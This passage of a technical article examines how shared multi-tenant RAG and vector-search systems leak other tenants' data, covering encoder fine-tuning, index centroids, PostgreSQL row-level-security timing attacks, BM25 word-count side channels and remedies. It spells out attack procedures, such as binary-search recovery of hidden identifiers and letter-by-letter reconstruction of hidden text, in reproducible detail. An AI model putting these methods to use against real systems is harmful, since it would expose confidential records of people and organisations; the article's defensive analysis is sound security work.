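An operator can avoid the leak by sampling only from the tenant's own documents, which would keep any accuracy gained from the context of a specialised collection. Morris and Rush's encoder can also run with empty placeholders instead of a sample, in which case it behaves like an ordinary encoder. It is unclear whether this reduces accuracy much. Morris and Rush found that context helped in every setting they tested, especially with small collections of financial and medical documents, but *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reviews several ways of adding context and concludes that the benefit is not reliable.

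Other contextual encoders use only the document that contains the chunk. MongoDB's voyage-context-4, for example, processes a full document in one pass and produces a vector for each chunk. If the whole document belongs to one tenant, the context comes only from that tenant.

### Encoders trained on tenants' data

An operator may also fine-tune an encoder, that is, train it further on local examples so that it handles the organisation's vocabulary better. If the examples come from several tenants, the weights W depend on all of those tenants' examples, and so does every vector the encoder produces.

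Text encoders commonly learn from pairs that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it. For a question q and its passage d, the training method that Nussbaum and Duderstadt describe minimises

L = −log [ exp(s(q, d)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d′)/τ) ]

where s is similarity, the sum runs over all the passages d′ in the training batch, and τ is a constant. This contrastive training raises the similarity of the true pair relative to the wrong pairs.

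Membership inference uses such changes to test whether a particular example was in the training data. The analyst could guess a question and a passage from the memo and check whether the encoder scores them as unusually similar. If the original encoder is public, the analyst can compare the scores before and after fine-tuning. A high score is weak evidence by itself, because the encoder may have learned the topic from other examples. Even a reliable test would only confirm text the analyst had already guessed.

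Song and Raghunathan's *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020), better known for recovering words from vectors, included an early test of whether text encoders leak which inputs they were trained on. It found moderate leakage for rare training inputs, which may include a tenant's confidential project name.

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, tested whether encoders that match text with images or sound reveal if a person's name was in their training data. Their method starts with an image or sound made of random noise and adjusts it to bring its vector closer to the name's vector, then repeats this from new noise. If the name was in the training data, the results should match it more closely and resemble each other more. The method compares both measures with those for meaningless strings.

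Cheng and colleagues report strong detection, but their method needs gradients, which describe how the encoder's output responds to small changes in its input. Someone with a copy of the model can compute gradients, but a co-tenant who sees only search results can't. Neither study tested an encoder fine-tuned on several tenants' documents, so the size of the risk in a shared RAG system is uncertain.

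Fine-tuning only on public text avoids exposing any tenant's documents in this way. A separate encoder for each tenant also works, but vectors from different encoders are not directly comparable, so each tenant needs its own index.

### Indexes fitted to everyone's vectors

Even if each vector depends only on its own text, the database may build its index from all tenants' vectors together. One common method groups vectors into clusters and stores each cluster's average as its centre. A search compares the question's vector with the centres and looks only inside the nearest clusters.

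A constructed example using the shipping company's vectors shows how this can leak, though its clusters are far smaller than those in a real database. At first, the budget chunk (5, 0) and the port fees chunk (0, 5) are each alone in a cluster, so each chunk is its cluster's centre. The analyst's question (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.80 to the budget centre and 0.60 to the port fees centre, so the database searches the budget cluster and returns the budget chunk.

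The legal department now uploads its chunk (3, 4), which is closer to the port fees centre (0.80) than to the budget centre (0.60). It joins the port fees cluster, and the centre moves to the average of the two vectors, (1.5, 4.5). The question's similarity to this centre is

(4×1.5 + 3×4.5) / (5 × 4.74) = 19.5 / 23.7 ≈ 0.82

which is higher than its 0.80 for the budget centre. The database now searches the port fees cluster. It excludes the legal chunk, as it should, and returns the port fees chunk. The analyst has asked the same question and received a different permitted answer, even though the database never considered the legal chunk as a result.

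An analyst who could see the centre itself would learn more. This might happen if the operator gave each tenant a downloadable index that included the shared centres. When a cluster of n vectors with centre c gains one vector x, the new centre is c′ = (nc + x)/(n + 1), and therefore

x = (n + 1)c′ − nc

In the example, 2×(1.5, 4.5) − (0, 5) = (3, 4), which is exactly the legal chunk's vector.

The calculation magnifies rounding errors in the centres roughly in proportion to n. With 10,000 vectors and centres stored to seven decimal places, the error in each coordinate is at most about 0.001, so precision need not be the main obstacle. The attacker must also know n and that the cluster changed by only one vector. If 50 documents arrived between two versions of the index, the formula would give only the sum of their vectors.

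Search results are a weaker signal. One new vector among 10,000 hardly moves a cluster's centre, and a database that searches several clusters would usually find the same chunks anyway. An attacker would need a question almost exactly on the boundary between searching a cluster and skipping it. If the database never updates its centres after fitting them, later uploads can't move them.

Some databases also compress vectors with a codebook, a list of typical vector pieces. They replace each piece of a vector with the number of its closest entry. When the entries are cluster averages, the same arithmetic applies to them.

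A simpler kind of compression stores each coordinate as an 8-bit integer. *Embedding Quantization*, from the documentation of the widely used embedding library Sentence Transformers, explains that this requires a minimum and a maximum for each coordinate, which the software can compute from the vectors it is compressing. If those vectors come from several tenants, each limit is an exact value from one tenant's vector, and 768 coordinates give 1,536 such values. They come from many documents, so they wouldn't normally reveal one complete vector, but a document with unusual content could set several limits.

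The library also accepts ranges computed from a separate calibration set. If the operator uses public text for this set, the ranges contain no tenants' values, but compression may be less accurate for documents that differ greatly from that text. The same precaution works for cluster centres and codebooks.

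## What do response times and missing results reveal about hidden documents?

Once the vectors are in the database, the tenant filter decides which chunks a user receives. Even a correct filter takes time to run and can leave gaps in the results. Researchers have measured the timing most thoroughly in relational databases, which store data in tables. Their findings matter for RAG because pgvector, one of the vector stores Arceo and Narsing recommend, is an extension of the relational database PostgreSQL.

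### Why a database may check permission last

Row-level security is a database feature that attaches an access rule, called a policy, to a table. *RLS Side Channels* (Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison, 2023) gives the example of several clinics that share one table of patients. A second table lists each doctor's clinic, and the policy lets doctors see only their own clinic's patients. When a doctor looks up a patient number, the database adds the policy to the query as a second condition and returns only rows that meet both.

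The doctor gets the same rows whichever condition the database checks first, but the order affects security and speed. If a user's condition divides by a column's value and the database runs it on hidden rows, an error message could reveal that one of them contains a zero. PostgreSQL therefore checks the policy first by default. This is slow in a large table because the database usually has to go through every row.

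To save time, PostgreSQL treats some operators, including =, < and >, as leakproof, meaning that they have no visible side effects such as error messages. If a user's condition contains only leakproof operators, the database may check it first with an index, a sorted structure that finds matching rows without searching the whole table. It then applies the policy only to the matches.

If a doctor looks up a number that doesn't exist, the policy has nothing to check. If the number belongs to another clinic's patient, the policy has to check one row, which it rejects. The doctor sees an empty result both times, but the second one takes longer to arrive. Let T be the table, Q(T) the rows that match the user's condition, and P the policy:

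response time ≈ time to find Q(T) + time to apply P to Q(T)

The first part hardly varies between similar queries when the index is in memory. The second part grows with the number of matching rows, including the hidden ones.

Dar and colleagues used this difference to test whether a number is in the table. The attacker times lookups of one number that is in the table and one that isn't, then sets a threshold halfway between the two times. If looking up a third number takes longer than the threshold, that number is in the table. The attacker repeats each lookup and keeps the fastest time, since interference from other work mostly adds delay.

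The test used a PostgreSQL service managed by Amazon, with two million patient rows. Lookups took 0.38 milliseconds on average for numbers that didn't exist and 0.89 milliseconds for hidden patients. Over 24 hours of varying load, the test was right 99.77% of the time when run from the same data-centre zone and 99.63% from another zone. Microsoft's SQL Server had the same weakness, but the gap was only about 0.02 milliseconds.

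PostgreSQL's developers had discussed such leaks while designing the feature. On the pgsql-hackers mailing list, KaiGai Kohei argued that a covert channel was an acceptable limitation as long as it could carry only a little data. An existence test seems to fit that description, because it checks one guess at a time and a nine-digit number has a billion possible values.

### From testing a value to searching for one

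*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) describes an attack that gets around this limit by testing ranges. Suppose a hidden number lies between 0 and 15. The attacker tests whether any row has a number from 0 to 7, and then from 8 to 15. If only the second range contains a number, the attacker splits that range in half and tests again. Four rounds are enough to find the number, and 30 are enough for a billion possible values. If the table holds many hidden numbers, the attacker keeps splitting only the ranges that contain one.

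This is a binary search. It takes on the order of |S| log |D| tests, where S is the set of values in the table and D is the set of possible values, compared with |D| tests for trying every value.

Espiritu and Cash built a table of one million patients divided among 10,000 clinics. Their attacker had a doctor's account and could send any read query. The attacker knew the names of the columns and the range of possible values, but nothing about the data itself. The attacker tried to recover every patient's nine-digit identifier.

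| Method | Queries | Time | Identifiers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every number (extrapolated) | 2 billion | About 70 hours | 100% |
| Binary search, one process | 40.4 million | 150 minutes | 99.99% |
| Binary search, 4 processes | 40.3 million | 42 minutes | 99.49% |
| Binary search, 16 processes | 11.6 million | 11 minutes | 7.77% |

The last attempt failed because the attacker's own queries overloaded the database and disturbed the timing. Binary search also has no advantage when nearly every possible value is in use. For postcodes, where 99,995 of 100,000 possible values appeared in the table, binary search took 7.0 minutes, while trying every value took 3.3 minutes.

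One wrong "empty" result makes the search miss everything in that range. If each test is right 99.9% of the time, a path of 30 tests succeeds 0.999³⁰ ≈ 97% of the time. At 99% accuracy, this falls to 74%. The largest ranges usually contain many rows, which lengthens the delay and makes errors less likely where they would cause the search to miss the most rows.

An attacker who has a list of identifiers and a list of postcodes must still work out which postcode belongs to which patient. To do this, the attacker picks one identifier, tests whether any row combines it with a postcode from the first half of the list, and keeps halving until one postcode remains. Espiritu and Cash tested this step on 100,000 rows, starting from correct lists of the values in each column. They rebuilt every row without error in about 1.3 hours, using 14.3 million queries.

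The order of the columns made a large difference. When the attacker started with age, then added postcode and finally the identifier, the attack took 7.7 hours and recovered 71% of the rows. Many patients share an age, so the database did a lot of work before it reached the final match, and the variation in that work obscured the signal.

These results weaken the argument that the channel carries too little information to matter. The identifier search sent about 4,500 queries a second and used two per test, so the attacker received more than 2,000 yes-or-no answers a second.

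### What weakens the signal

The main factor is how long the policy takes to check a row. The policy in these experiments, which Espiritu and Cash call a join policy, looked up the doctor's clinic in a second table. They also tested an inline policy, which compares the row's clinic with a value already stored in the user's session. Their measurements of single existence tests, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, show how much harder the inline policy is to attack.

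| Conditions | Correct after one try | Correct after eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| Join policy, no other load | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Join policy, processor 95% busy | 96.4% | 99.99% |
| Join policy, processor 50% busy, attacker about 3,000 km away | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| Inline policy, no other load | 72.7% | 95.6% |
| Inline policy, processor 50% busy | 57.1% | 71.9% |

Load and distance slow the attack on a join policy, but repeating the tests a few times largely offsets this. Under the inline policy, even with 95.6% accuracy per test, only about a quarter of 30-test paths would succeed if errors were independent and equally likely at each step, though an attacker could still check individual guesses.

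Rasin, Herbick and colleagues (2024), in *On Vulnerability of Access Control Restrictions to Timing Attacks*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They used 148,654 salary records from San Francisco and a policy that let a user see only the health department. Each query returned five visible rows and matched between 2 and 232 hidden ones. With this simple policy, queries on only one of the three larger ranges took significantly longer than queries on the smallest, and that range didn't have the most hidden rows.

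Rasin and colleagues then added a one-millisecond pause to the policy to imitate a slower check. Response time rose by about 2.3 milliseconds for each hidden row. They estimated from the response time of a new query that it matched 86 hidden rows, when the true number was 79.

They doubted that differences below a millisecond were usable in practice, but their method made such differences hard to see because they restarted the database before every run, which emptied its cache, and compared average times. Dar and colleagues instead kept the index in memory and used the fastest of several attempts. Espiritu and Cash's database was only 185 megabytes, so it also fitted in memory. They acknowledge that this favours the attacker, and that a larger database or a load balancer between the two machines could add noise. Encrypting the disk made no difference, because the database works on decrypted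 data in memory.

Rate limits would stop the bulk attack, since 40.4 million queries would take about 15 months at one query a second. Rate limits would do much less to protect one person. If the attacker already knows a patient's identifier, finding the postcode among 100,000 values takes 17 tests, and finding the age among 120 values takes 7. At two queries per test, that is 48 queries, which would take less than a minute at the same rate. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also get in the way of normal work. Rasin and colleagues suggest that administrators look for suspicious patterns of queries instead.

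### An index that starts with the tenant

The leak arises because the database searches everyone's values before it checks who is asking. Espiritu and Cash fixed this with two changes. One was to replace the index on each column with a composite index, which sorts rows first by clinic and then by the column's value. This groups each clinic's values together, like the names under one town in a regional phone book, so a search can stay within one clinic's values.

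The database does this only if it can determine which clinic the policy requires. The original policy hid the lookup inside a function that the query planner couldn't inspect. Espiritu and Cash rewrote the policy as a direct comparison between the row's clinic and the doctor's, so the planner could determine the clinic once and go straight to that clinic's section of the index.

With both changes, the existence test was right 49.0–52.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With either change alone, it was still right every time. The planner can't use a composite index unless it can connect the policy to it, and clarifying the policy alone leaves everyone's values mixed together in the index.

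The remedy works only for policies that amount to a simple condition on one or more columns, so it may not work for a rule that needs a separate calculation for each row. Each searchable column also needs its own composite index, and administrators who search across all clinics get slower results.

Dar and colleagues earlier proposed a different fix for unique values such as patient numbers. When a lookup finds nothing, the database applies the policy to a dummy row, so the lookup takes as long as a successful one. This had little effect on performance. With values that many rows share, such as ages, the database would have to slow every query to match the one with the most results, so they advise against using row-level security on such columns.

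### What carries over to a table of vectors

A pgvector table usually has ordinary columns beside the vectors, such as a document's date, title or customer number. If users can filter on an indexed column, PostgreSQL may search that index before applying the policy, as it did with the patient numbers. EDB's *Securing pgvector*, a guide from a PostgreSQL vendor, recommends a policy that compares each row's tenant with a value in the user's session. That policy resembles the inline one, so the signal should be weak. Ordinary RAG users are also limited to the filters that the interface offers and can't send arbitrary database queries.

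A lookup by number can match anywhere from zero to thousands of hidden rows, and the policy's work varies accordingly. A basic vector search always collects a fixed number of the nearest candidates, so the policy checks about the same number each time, but the number that pass varies.

EDB explains that row-level security doesn't restrict pgvector's path through an approximate index, because the search covers the index broadly and the filter runs afterwards. In an example from pgvector's documentation, copied on pgEdge's website, a search collects 40 candidates and a condition matches 10% of rows, so four candidates remain on average. pgvector therefore doesn't fully fit Arceo and Narsing's description of it as a database that filters during the search. The filter runs inside the database, but hidden vectors still take up places among the candidates.

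In PGXN's *pgvector*, the contents list for version 0.8.2 includes sections on filtering but none on row-level security, so an operator could easily miss the connection between the two. The vector extension that comes with the database DuckDB has the same problem. According to *Making HNSW actually work with WHERE clauses*, it also filters after its index search and often returns nothing at all. DigitalOcean's *Best Practices for Advanced PostgreSQL Vector Workloads* is unusual among vendor guides in warning that filtering after retrieval can leak metadata as well as lose results.

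### Counting hidden chunks

Suppose a system collects the 25 nearest chunks, removes those the user may not read, and returns up to five of the rest. If the finance analyst asks about Halden Marine and receives only three, the other 22 candidates must have been hidden. More generally, if the system collects K candidates and returns r chunks, with a maximum of k, then

hidden candidates = K − r, if r < k
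hidden candidates ≤ K − k, if r = k

A full set of five results tells the analyst only that at most 20 of the candidates were hidden.

The calculation works only if nothing else removes candidates. Many systems also drop duplicates, deleted documents or chunks below a minimum similarity, which reduces the count. The analyst must also know K, though they might estimate it by experimenting with their own documents. A chat interface may show only an answer and a few citations, which hides the exact number of results.

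"Near" is also relative to what the store contains. The 22 hidden chunks are among the 25 closest to the question, but even the closest chunk to an unusual question may have little to do with it. If the search was exact, a missing finance chunk sets a lower limit on the hidden chunks' similarity to the question, as the port fees chunk did earlier. An approximate search might have missed the finance chunk even if it was closer than the hidden ones.

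A single empty result is hard to interpret. If finance owned a tenth of the store and tenants' chunks were mixed at random, a search with 40 candidates would return nothing only 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5% of the time. But real documents cluster by topic, so an empty result might mean that finance has written nothing about the subject. Comparing Halden Marine with other rivals is therefore informative only if finance has similar files on each.

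With 25 candidates and five result slots, a user gets fewer than five results only when at least 21 hidden chunks are closer to the query than the user's fifth-best permitted chunk. The shipping company's memo might have only two or three chunks, too few to cause a shortfall on their own.

An attacker with accounts at two tenants could get around this by storing 20 chunks close to a chosen text under the first account and five slightly less similar ones under the second, then searching from the second. If no other chunk is closer than those five, all five come back. If one hidden chunk is closer, it pushes one of the five out of the results and only four come back. By changing how similar the five chunks are, the attacker could narrow down the hidden chunk's similarity to the chosen text, much as Espiritu and Cash narrowed down a number. No published experiment seems to have tested this hypothetical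 attack, and duplicate checks or an approximate search could make it fail.

Arceo and Narsing's system also collected 25 candidates to return five. Its recall fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks in the store to 0.002 with 50,000, and at each size they tested, recall equalled 100 divided by the number of chunks.

An attacker learns most from a store of intermediate size, where some questions get full results and others don't, so the leak doesn't grow at the same rate as the loss of recall. At 100 chunks, no results were missing, so their absence couldn't reveal anything. At 50,000, at least 99% of queries must have come back without a correct chunk, so an attacker could learn almost nothing from an empty result about the topic of a particular question. Arceo and Narsing reported average recall and not the number of results for each question, so their experiment doesn't show how well a user could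 distinguish questions with full results from those without.

### Fewer results or a longer search

Since version 0.8.0, pgvector has offered a way to avoid missing results, a problem PostgreSQL's release announcement calls "overfiltering". If too few candidates pass the filter, the search goes back to the index for more. It stops when it has enough results or reaches a limit, as pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* explains. The feature is off by default, according to Crunchy Data's *Hybrid Search Patterns with Postgres and pgvector*, which sets the limit at 20,000 rows in its example.

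Continuing the search until it finds enough permitted results improves search quality, but the response time can then leak information that the number of results leaked before. If a share p of the chunks near a question is open to the user, the search must examine about k/p candidates to find k permitted chunks. To return ten results, it needs about 100 candidates when p is 10% and about 1,000 when p is 1%. If it reaches a limit of 20,000 rows with fewer than ten results, the user can infer that less than 0.05% of the rows it examined were permitted.

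The policy also has to check each extra candidate, which brings back the timing signal from ordinary row-level security. In Dar and colleagues' experiment, checking one hidden row added about half a millisecond, and at that rate 900 more hidden candidates would add about 0.45 seconds. An inline policy like the one EDB recommends would add far less.

The search itself takes longer too. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) reports that search time in HNSW, a common index that links each vector to its neighbours, closely follows the number of candidates the search keeps under consideration (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). This supports the prediction, but the measurement varied a search setting, not the number of hidden documents.

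No published experiment seems to have measured how documents hidden by a permission filter change how long a vector search takes. Arceo and Narsing timed stores of different sizes, but they didn't compare questions close to hidden documents with questions far from them. Espiritu and Cash looked for a timing difference in text search engines and found none as reliable as PostgreSQL's, so they used relevance scores for those engines instead.

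The closest measurement concerns deleted vectors. Many databases only mark a vector as deleted and leave it in the index, so searches still pass through it but don't return it. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an HNSW index of 1,000 Wikipedia texts, 50 of which were deleted. Searches near the deleted texts took 34.8 microseconds when the vectors stayed in the index and 33.3 microseconds when they were removed from it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the time fell by 4.3% while the number of vector comparisons fell by only 0.4%, so it is unclear how much of the time saved came from skipping the deleted vectors.

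Chakraborttii and colleagues also found that 95% of the nearest-neighbour lists differed between the two conditions. This suggests that vectors a user can't see may change which visible ones an approximate search finds. However, their index can't remove vectors, so true deletion presumably meant building a new index, and its different links could explain part of the change.

An attacker with query access could try to use the time difference, but a gap of 1.5 microseconds would be very hard to exploit from outside the local network. Dar and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers could detect differences of 0.15 microseconds on a local network, but only 10–50 microseconds over longer distances. In a RAG system, the encoder also has to process the question first, which took between 32 and 130 milliseconds for the same text in Gu and colleagues' audit.

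The longer searches that pgvector uses to replace missing results could produce a much larger gap in response times, especially if the access policy is slow to evaluate. To test this, an operator could repeat questions with and without a group of hidden documents close to them, and compare the response times and the number of results. If no results are missing but the times differ, a fixed limit on the search would cap the delay, but any search that reached the limit would again return too few results. A search confined to the tenant's own partition or index, as EDB advises for strict isolation, avoids both effects because hidden vectors never become candidates.

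## Can relevance scores reveal hidden documents?

A search that never considers another tenant's vectors can still leak information if its scores depend on that tenant's documents. Keyword scores have this problem because they depend on how many documents in the index contain each word. Cosine similarity with an ordinary encoder avoids it by comparing the question with one chunk at a time.

Many RAG systems use both kinds of score. Vector search can miss an exact name or product code, so hybrid search also runs a keyword search and merges the two sets of results. LlamaIndex's *Hybrid RAG with Qdrant*, a recipe for multi-tenant systems, combines embeddings with BM25, a popular formula for scoring keyword matches.

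### How a hidden word changes a score

BM25 gives more weight to rarer words. If an index holds N documents and n of them contain the word t, the word's weight, or inverse document frequency, is

idf(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In a RAG store, each chunk counts as a document. The score of document d for the word t also depends on how often d contains t and how long d is:

score(d, t) = idf(t) · f / (f + k₁(1 − b + b · L/A))

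Here f is the number of times t appears in d, L is the length of d, A is the average length of all documents, and k₁ and b are constants. The score for a search with several words is the sum of the scores for each word.

Suppose the shipping company's store holds 1,000 chunks, including two notes of equal length that the finance analyst has just uploaded. One contains "Halden" once, and the other contains a made-up word once. The made-up word appears in only one chunk, so its weight is ln(1 + 999.5/1.5) ≈ 6.50.

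If no other chunk mentions Halden, the two notes get the same score. If one legal chunk does, the weight of "Halden" falls to ln(1 + 998.5/2.5) ≈ 5.99, and the analyst's note scores 8% lower than the one with the made-up word. With ten hidden chunks, the weight falls to about 4.47. The analyst can therefore tell whether any hidden chunks contain the word and estimate how many do.

Filtering before the search doesn't prevent this if the index still counts everyone's words.

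### From desktop search to GitHub

*A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* (Büttcher and Clarke, 2005) describes this leak in desktop search. Apple's Spotlight kept one index for all of a computer's users and removed forbidden files from the results after each search. Büttcher and Clarke didn't know Spotlight's scoring formula, so they worked out an attack on BM25 instead.

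Büttcher and Clarke describe an attacker who creates a few files containing made-up words and uses the relevance scores to calculate the size of the index and the average file length. With one new file and one search, the attacker can then count the files that contain any chosen word. Their example is an imagined industrial spy who tracks the names of chemical compounds to learn which ones a company uses in a secret process.

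Hiding the scores doesn't stop the attack, because the order of results also depends on how many files contain each word. The attacker creates one file with the target word and 1,000 files with a made-up word, then searches for both words. The file with the target word comes first if that word is rarer. The attacker can narrow down how many files contain the target word by changing the number of files with the made-up word.

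Live services are harder to attack. *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, 2017) tested GitHub, the database service Orchestrate.io, and Xen.do, which searched users' email and cloud storage. The attackers didn't know the exact scoring formulas, and scores changed constantly as other people edited their files. The services also split their indexes into parts called shards, each with its own word counts, so an attacker needs a document on the same shard as the target.

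To find the shards, Wang and colleagues put the same made-up word into two of their own documents. If both documents were on the same shard, each lowered the other's relevance score. They repeated this with 1,026 GitHub repositories over 104 hours and ended up with a document on each of 191 shards.

The noise was small compared with the signal. Over a minute of repeating one search on GitHub, the score varied by a few ten-thousandths, while a second document containing the word lowered it from 9.04 to 8.84.

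Wang and colleagues planted target documents under a second account to avoid exposing anyone's data. They ran 50 trials on GitHub, each with 50 planted words and 50 absent ones, and the test classified every word correctly. They also estimated how many documents contained a word, with an average error of about 0.4% for counts up to 999.

The planted words were long random strings that nobody else would have used. Short strings turn up by chance, so nearly every random string of four or five characters gave a false alarm. The false alarm rate fell below 0.5% for strings of at least nine characters.

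The test is most dangerous when the attacker already knows part of a secret. If they know the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number, a million combinations remain, and the card's check digit reduces these to 100,000. At GitHub's limit of 5,000 searches an hour, one account could try them all on one shard in 20 hours.

Wang and colleagues also tested GitHub's website, which ranked results without displaying scores. They put a target word in one of their own documents and a made-up word in another, then searched for both words together. Adding the target word to a hidden document reversed the order of the two results. The same test failed on Orchestrate.io, apparently because its scores also depended on the order of the words in the query.

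Xen.do responded by removing scores from its results. GitHub passed the report to Elastic, the company behind its search engine. Elastic suggested giving each tenant a separate index, turning off ranking, or keeping sensitive words out of the fields used for ranking. It acknowledged that separate indexes could be too expensive for large services. Orchestrate.io's owner announced that the service would close in March 2017.

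### Guessing a word letter by letter

Elasticsearch and its offshoot OpenSearch offer document-level security, which attaches a rule to a user's role and returns only documents that match the rule. The rule doesn't change the word counts used to compute relevance scores. Elasticsearch's *Security limitations* says that a restricted user could discover words that exist only in hidden documents and count the documents that contain them.

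An attacker can test whole words to check for a list of rivals, but this doesn't work for an unknown password or project name. In their attack on PostgreSQL, Espiritu and Cash found hidden numbers by repeatedly halving a range. They found a similar shortcut for text in the autocomplete feature.

An autocomplete search for "board hal" finds documents in which "board" is followed by a word beginning with "hal". To score a match, the engine normally adds the weight of "board" to the weights of the words in the index that begin with "hal", up to 50 words by default. These include words that appear only in hidden documents.

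To test for hidden words beginning with "hal", the attacker adds two documents that start with the same made-up word. The next word is "hal" plus a character the hidden text is unlikely to contain in one document, and a second made-up word in the other. The attacker then runs an autocomplete search for each document.

In an index of 1,000 documents, the shared word has a weight of 5.99 and each ending has a weight of 6.50, so both totals are about 12.5. If one hidden document contains "Halden", the total for "hal" rises to about 19.0, a much larger change than the 8% drop in the whole-word test. Some operators speed up autocomplete with a separate index of word beginnings, in which case a hidden match lowers the score instead.

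The attacker can now start with single characters, keep those that begin a hidden word, and try every possible next character. With 36 letters and digits, finding one six-character word takes at most 6 × 36 = 216 tests, compared with 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, to try every six-character string. The whole-word test then shows whether a prefix such as "hal" is also a complete word.

### From words to readable text

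This produces a list of words without their order. To recover the order, Espiritu and Cash used an index type called "search_as_you_type", which updates results with each keystroke. In their setup, it stored every run of two, three or four consecutive words as a separate entry with its own count. The attack first recovers single words, then uses them to find pairs, then three-word and four-word sequences.

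The attacker joins overlapping sequences. For example, "board votes on march" and "votes on march 12" share three words, so they form "board votes on march 12". If several sequences could come next, the program picks one that leads to a long, plausible passage, which may combine parts of different documents.

Espiritu and Cash tested the attack on emails from the energy company Enron, a public dataset.

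| Emails in the index | Four-word sequences recovered | Searches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 27,024 | 0.2 minutes |
| 10 | 721 | 560,884 | 3.9 minutes |
| 100 | 13,098 | 6.0 million | 59.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 76,809 | 31.8 million | About 6 hours |

The attack recovered every indexed sequence at each size, with no false ones. Joining the sequences into text was less exact. The examples from the 10-email test include long readable passages, one with a login name and password, but the program couldn't reliably separate one email from the next. Espiritu and Cash gave no accuracy figure for this step.

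The researchers call these results a best case for the attacker, who could see scores and add documents. All the emails were on one shard, and nobody else changed the index during the attack. On a live system, someone else could upload a document between two searches and give the attacker a wrong answer. Without the search_as_you_type index, the attacker would get the words but not the word sequences.

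The attack would also be hard to hide. For 1,000 emails, the attacker added about 1.9 million documents, even after packing many tests into each one. An upload limit or a basic alert should catch this, although checking a single name takes only two documents.

Some restricted users may not be able to write to the index at all. Elastic says users under document-level security can't perform write operations, but the requests it names are updates, and the attacker in the experiment only needed to add new documents. A RAG application that lets users upload files could let them do this.

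Espiritu and Cash reported their findings to Elastic and OpenSearch in January 2026. Elastic considered the problem a low priority, and OpenSearch sent only a basic acknowledgment.

### Removing hidden documents from the counts

Hiding scores makes the attack slower and prevents anyone from using similarity scores to solve for a stored vector. It also takes scores away from applications that need them. The order of results can still leak information, as it did on GitHub's website.

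A more complete remedy is to calculate the weights from only the documents the user may read. Büttcher and Clarke built a search engine that removes hidden files from each word's list before it counts or ranks anything. In a test on 528,155 documents, the optimized version was 12–17% slower than filtering afterwards when the user could read every file. It was 20–39% faster when the user could read 10% of them, because it had fewer files to score.

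A tenant in a shared store is usually closer to the 10% case, so this remedy might even save time. But the engine kept 32 bytes of permission data in memory for every file, which Büttcher and Clarke expected to become a problem with millions of files. Wang and colleagues add that a tenant with few documents may not have enough text to produce useful word weights.

Wang and colleagues instead proposed taking the counts from public text. They replaced the word counts of a collection of about 530,000 documents with counts from the Enron emails and ran 150 queries that already had human relevance ratings. With BM25, the share of relevant documents among the top five results fell from 0.44 to 0.43, and it didn't change among the top 20 or top 100. Searches took about 1% longer. Counts from all of English Wikipedia would need only about 250 megabytes.

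These results suggest that exact counts matter little for general English text, but they may matter more for a company's internal vocabulary. A project name missing from the public text would get the same default weight whether it appeared in one of the company's documents or in thousands.

If some documents in the store are public, the engine can count only those, but a store of private contracts and medical notes may have no public documents.

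Autocomplete needs a separate fix because a hidden word that begins with "hal" still adds its weight to the total, even if every weight comes from public text. Espiritu and Cash recommend including only words that the user may see, which takes one quick check per search. The engine could also leave the weights out of autocomplete scores. This wouldn't change the order of results in a single autocomplete search, since the weights are the same for every result, but it could when an application combines several such searches.

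### Whose words vector databases count

Qdrant applies the tenant filter during the search, but according to its *Configure Multitenancy*, tenants that share a shard also share its keyword statistics by default.

Since version 1.19.0, Qdrant has had a search setting called "idf" that limits the word statistics to documents matching a chosen filter, such as one tenant's. The application has to include this setting in each search, because a search without it uses counts from everyone's documents. If the filter matches no documents, Qdrant gives every word the same weight instead of using the shared counts, so this mistake harms ranking but not confidentiality.

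Qdrant presents the setting mainly as a way to make weights reflect how rare a word is within a tenant's data, so an operator who is happy with the search results might see no reason to use it.

Deleting a document may not remove the signal immediately. Qdrant's *Full-Text Search* explains that the statistics can include deleted data until the database rebuilds the affected part of the index. If the legal department deleted its memo, the analyst might still detect the word "Halden" until that rebuild.

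A tenant with its own shard doesn't have this problem with other tenants, because Qdrant counts words within each shard. LlamaIndex's recipe uses both tenant filters and shard routing. Qdrant also lets large tenants have their own shards while small ones share, but the small tenants still need the idf setting.

Weaviate gives each tenant a separate shard with its own keyword indexes, so the design should keep tenants' word counts separate. On Zilliz Cloud, a hosted version of Milvus, a word's weight reflects its rarity across the entire dataset, according to Zilliz's *BM25 Function*. An operator who keeps several tenants in one dataset there should test whether one tenant's uploads change another's scores.

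SingleStore's *BM25* describes two functions available in the database, one that uses statistics from the whole table and another that uses statistics from each partition. Partition-level statistics separate tenants only if no two tenants share a partition.

Wang and colleagues found the leak in keyword search in Elasticsearch and MySQL but not in PostgreSQL. This is somewhat reassuring for pgvector users who rely on PostgreSQL's built-in text search for the keyword half of a hybrid system, but the test is from about 2016 and doesn't cover extensions that add BM25.

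### What a user could learn from the answer alone

Most RAG users see only the model's answer, not the relevance scores. But the order of the chunks can determine which ones reach the prompt, so the answer may still reveal some of the information that the scores would.

Suppose the finance analyst uploads three notes of equal length, each giving a different code word. One note also contains "Halden", and the other two each contain a different made-up word. The analyst then asks for the code word in a question that includes "Halden" and both made-up words. If only the top chunk reaches the prompt, the code word in the answer reveals which note ranked first.

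The vector search also affects the ranking. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common way to merge the two lists, gives a chunk 1/(60 + rank) for each list and adds the two values. If the vector search ranks the Halden note first, and the keyword search also puts it first when all three notes tie, its total is 1/61 + 1/61 ≈ 0.0328, the highest of the three.

If a hidden chunk contains "Halden", the note falls to third place in the keyword list, and its total drops to 1/61 + 1/63 ≈ 0.0323. Another note, now first in the keyword list and second in the vector list, gets 1/61 + 1/62 ≈ 0.0325 and overtakes it. The model then gives a different code word, although it never received any hidden text.

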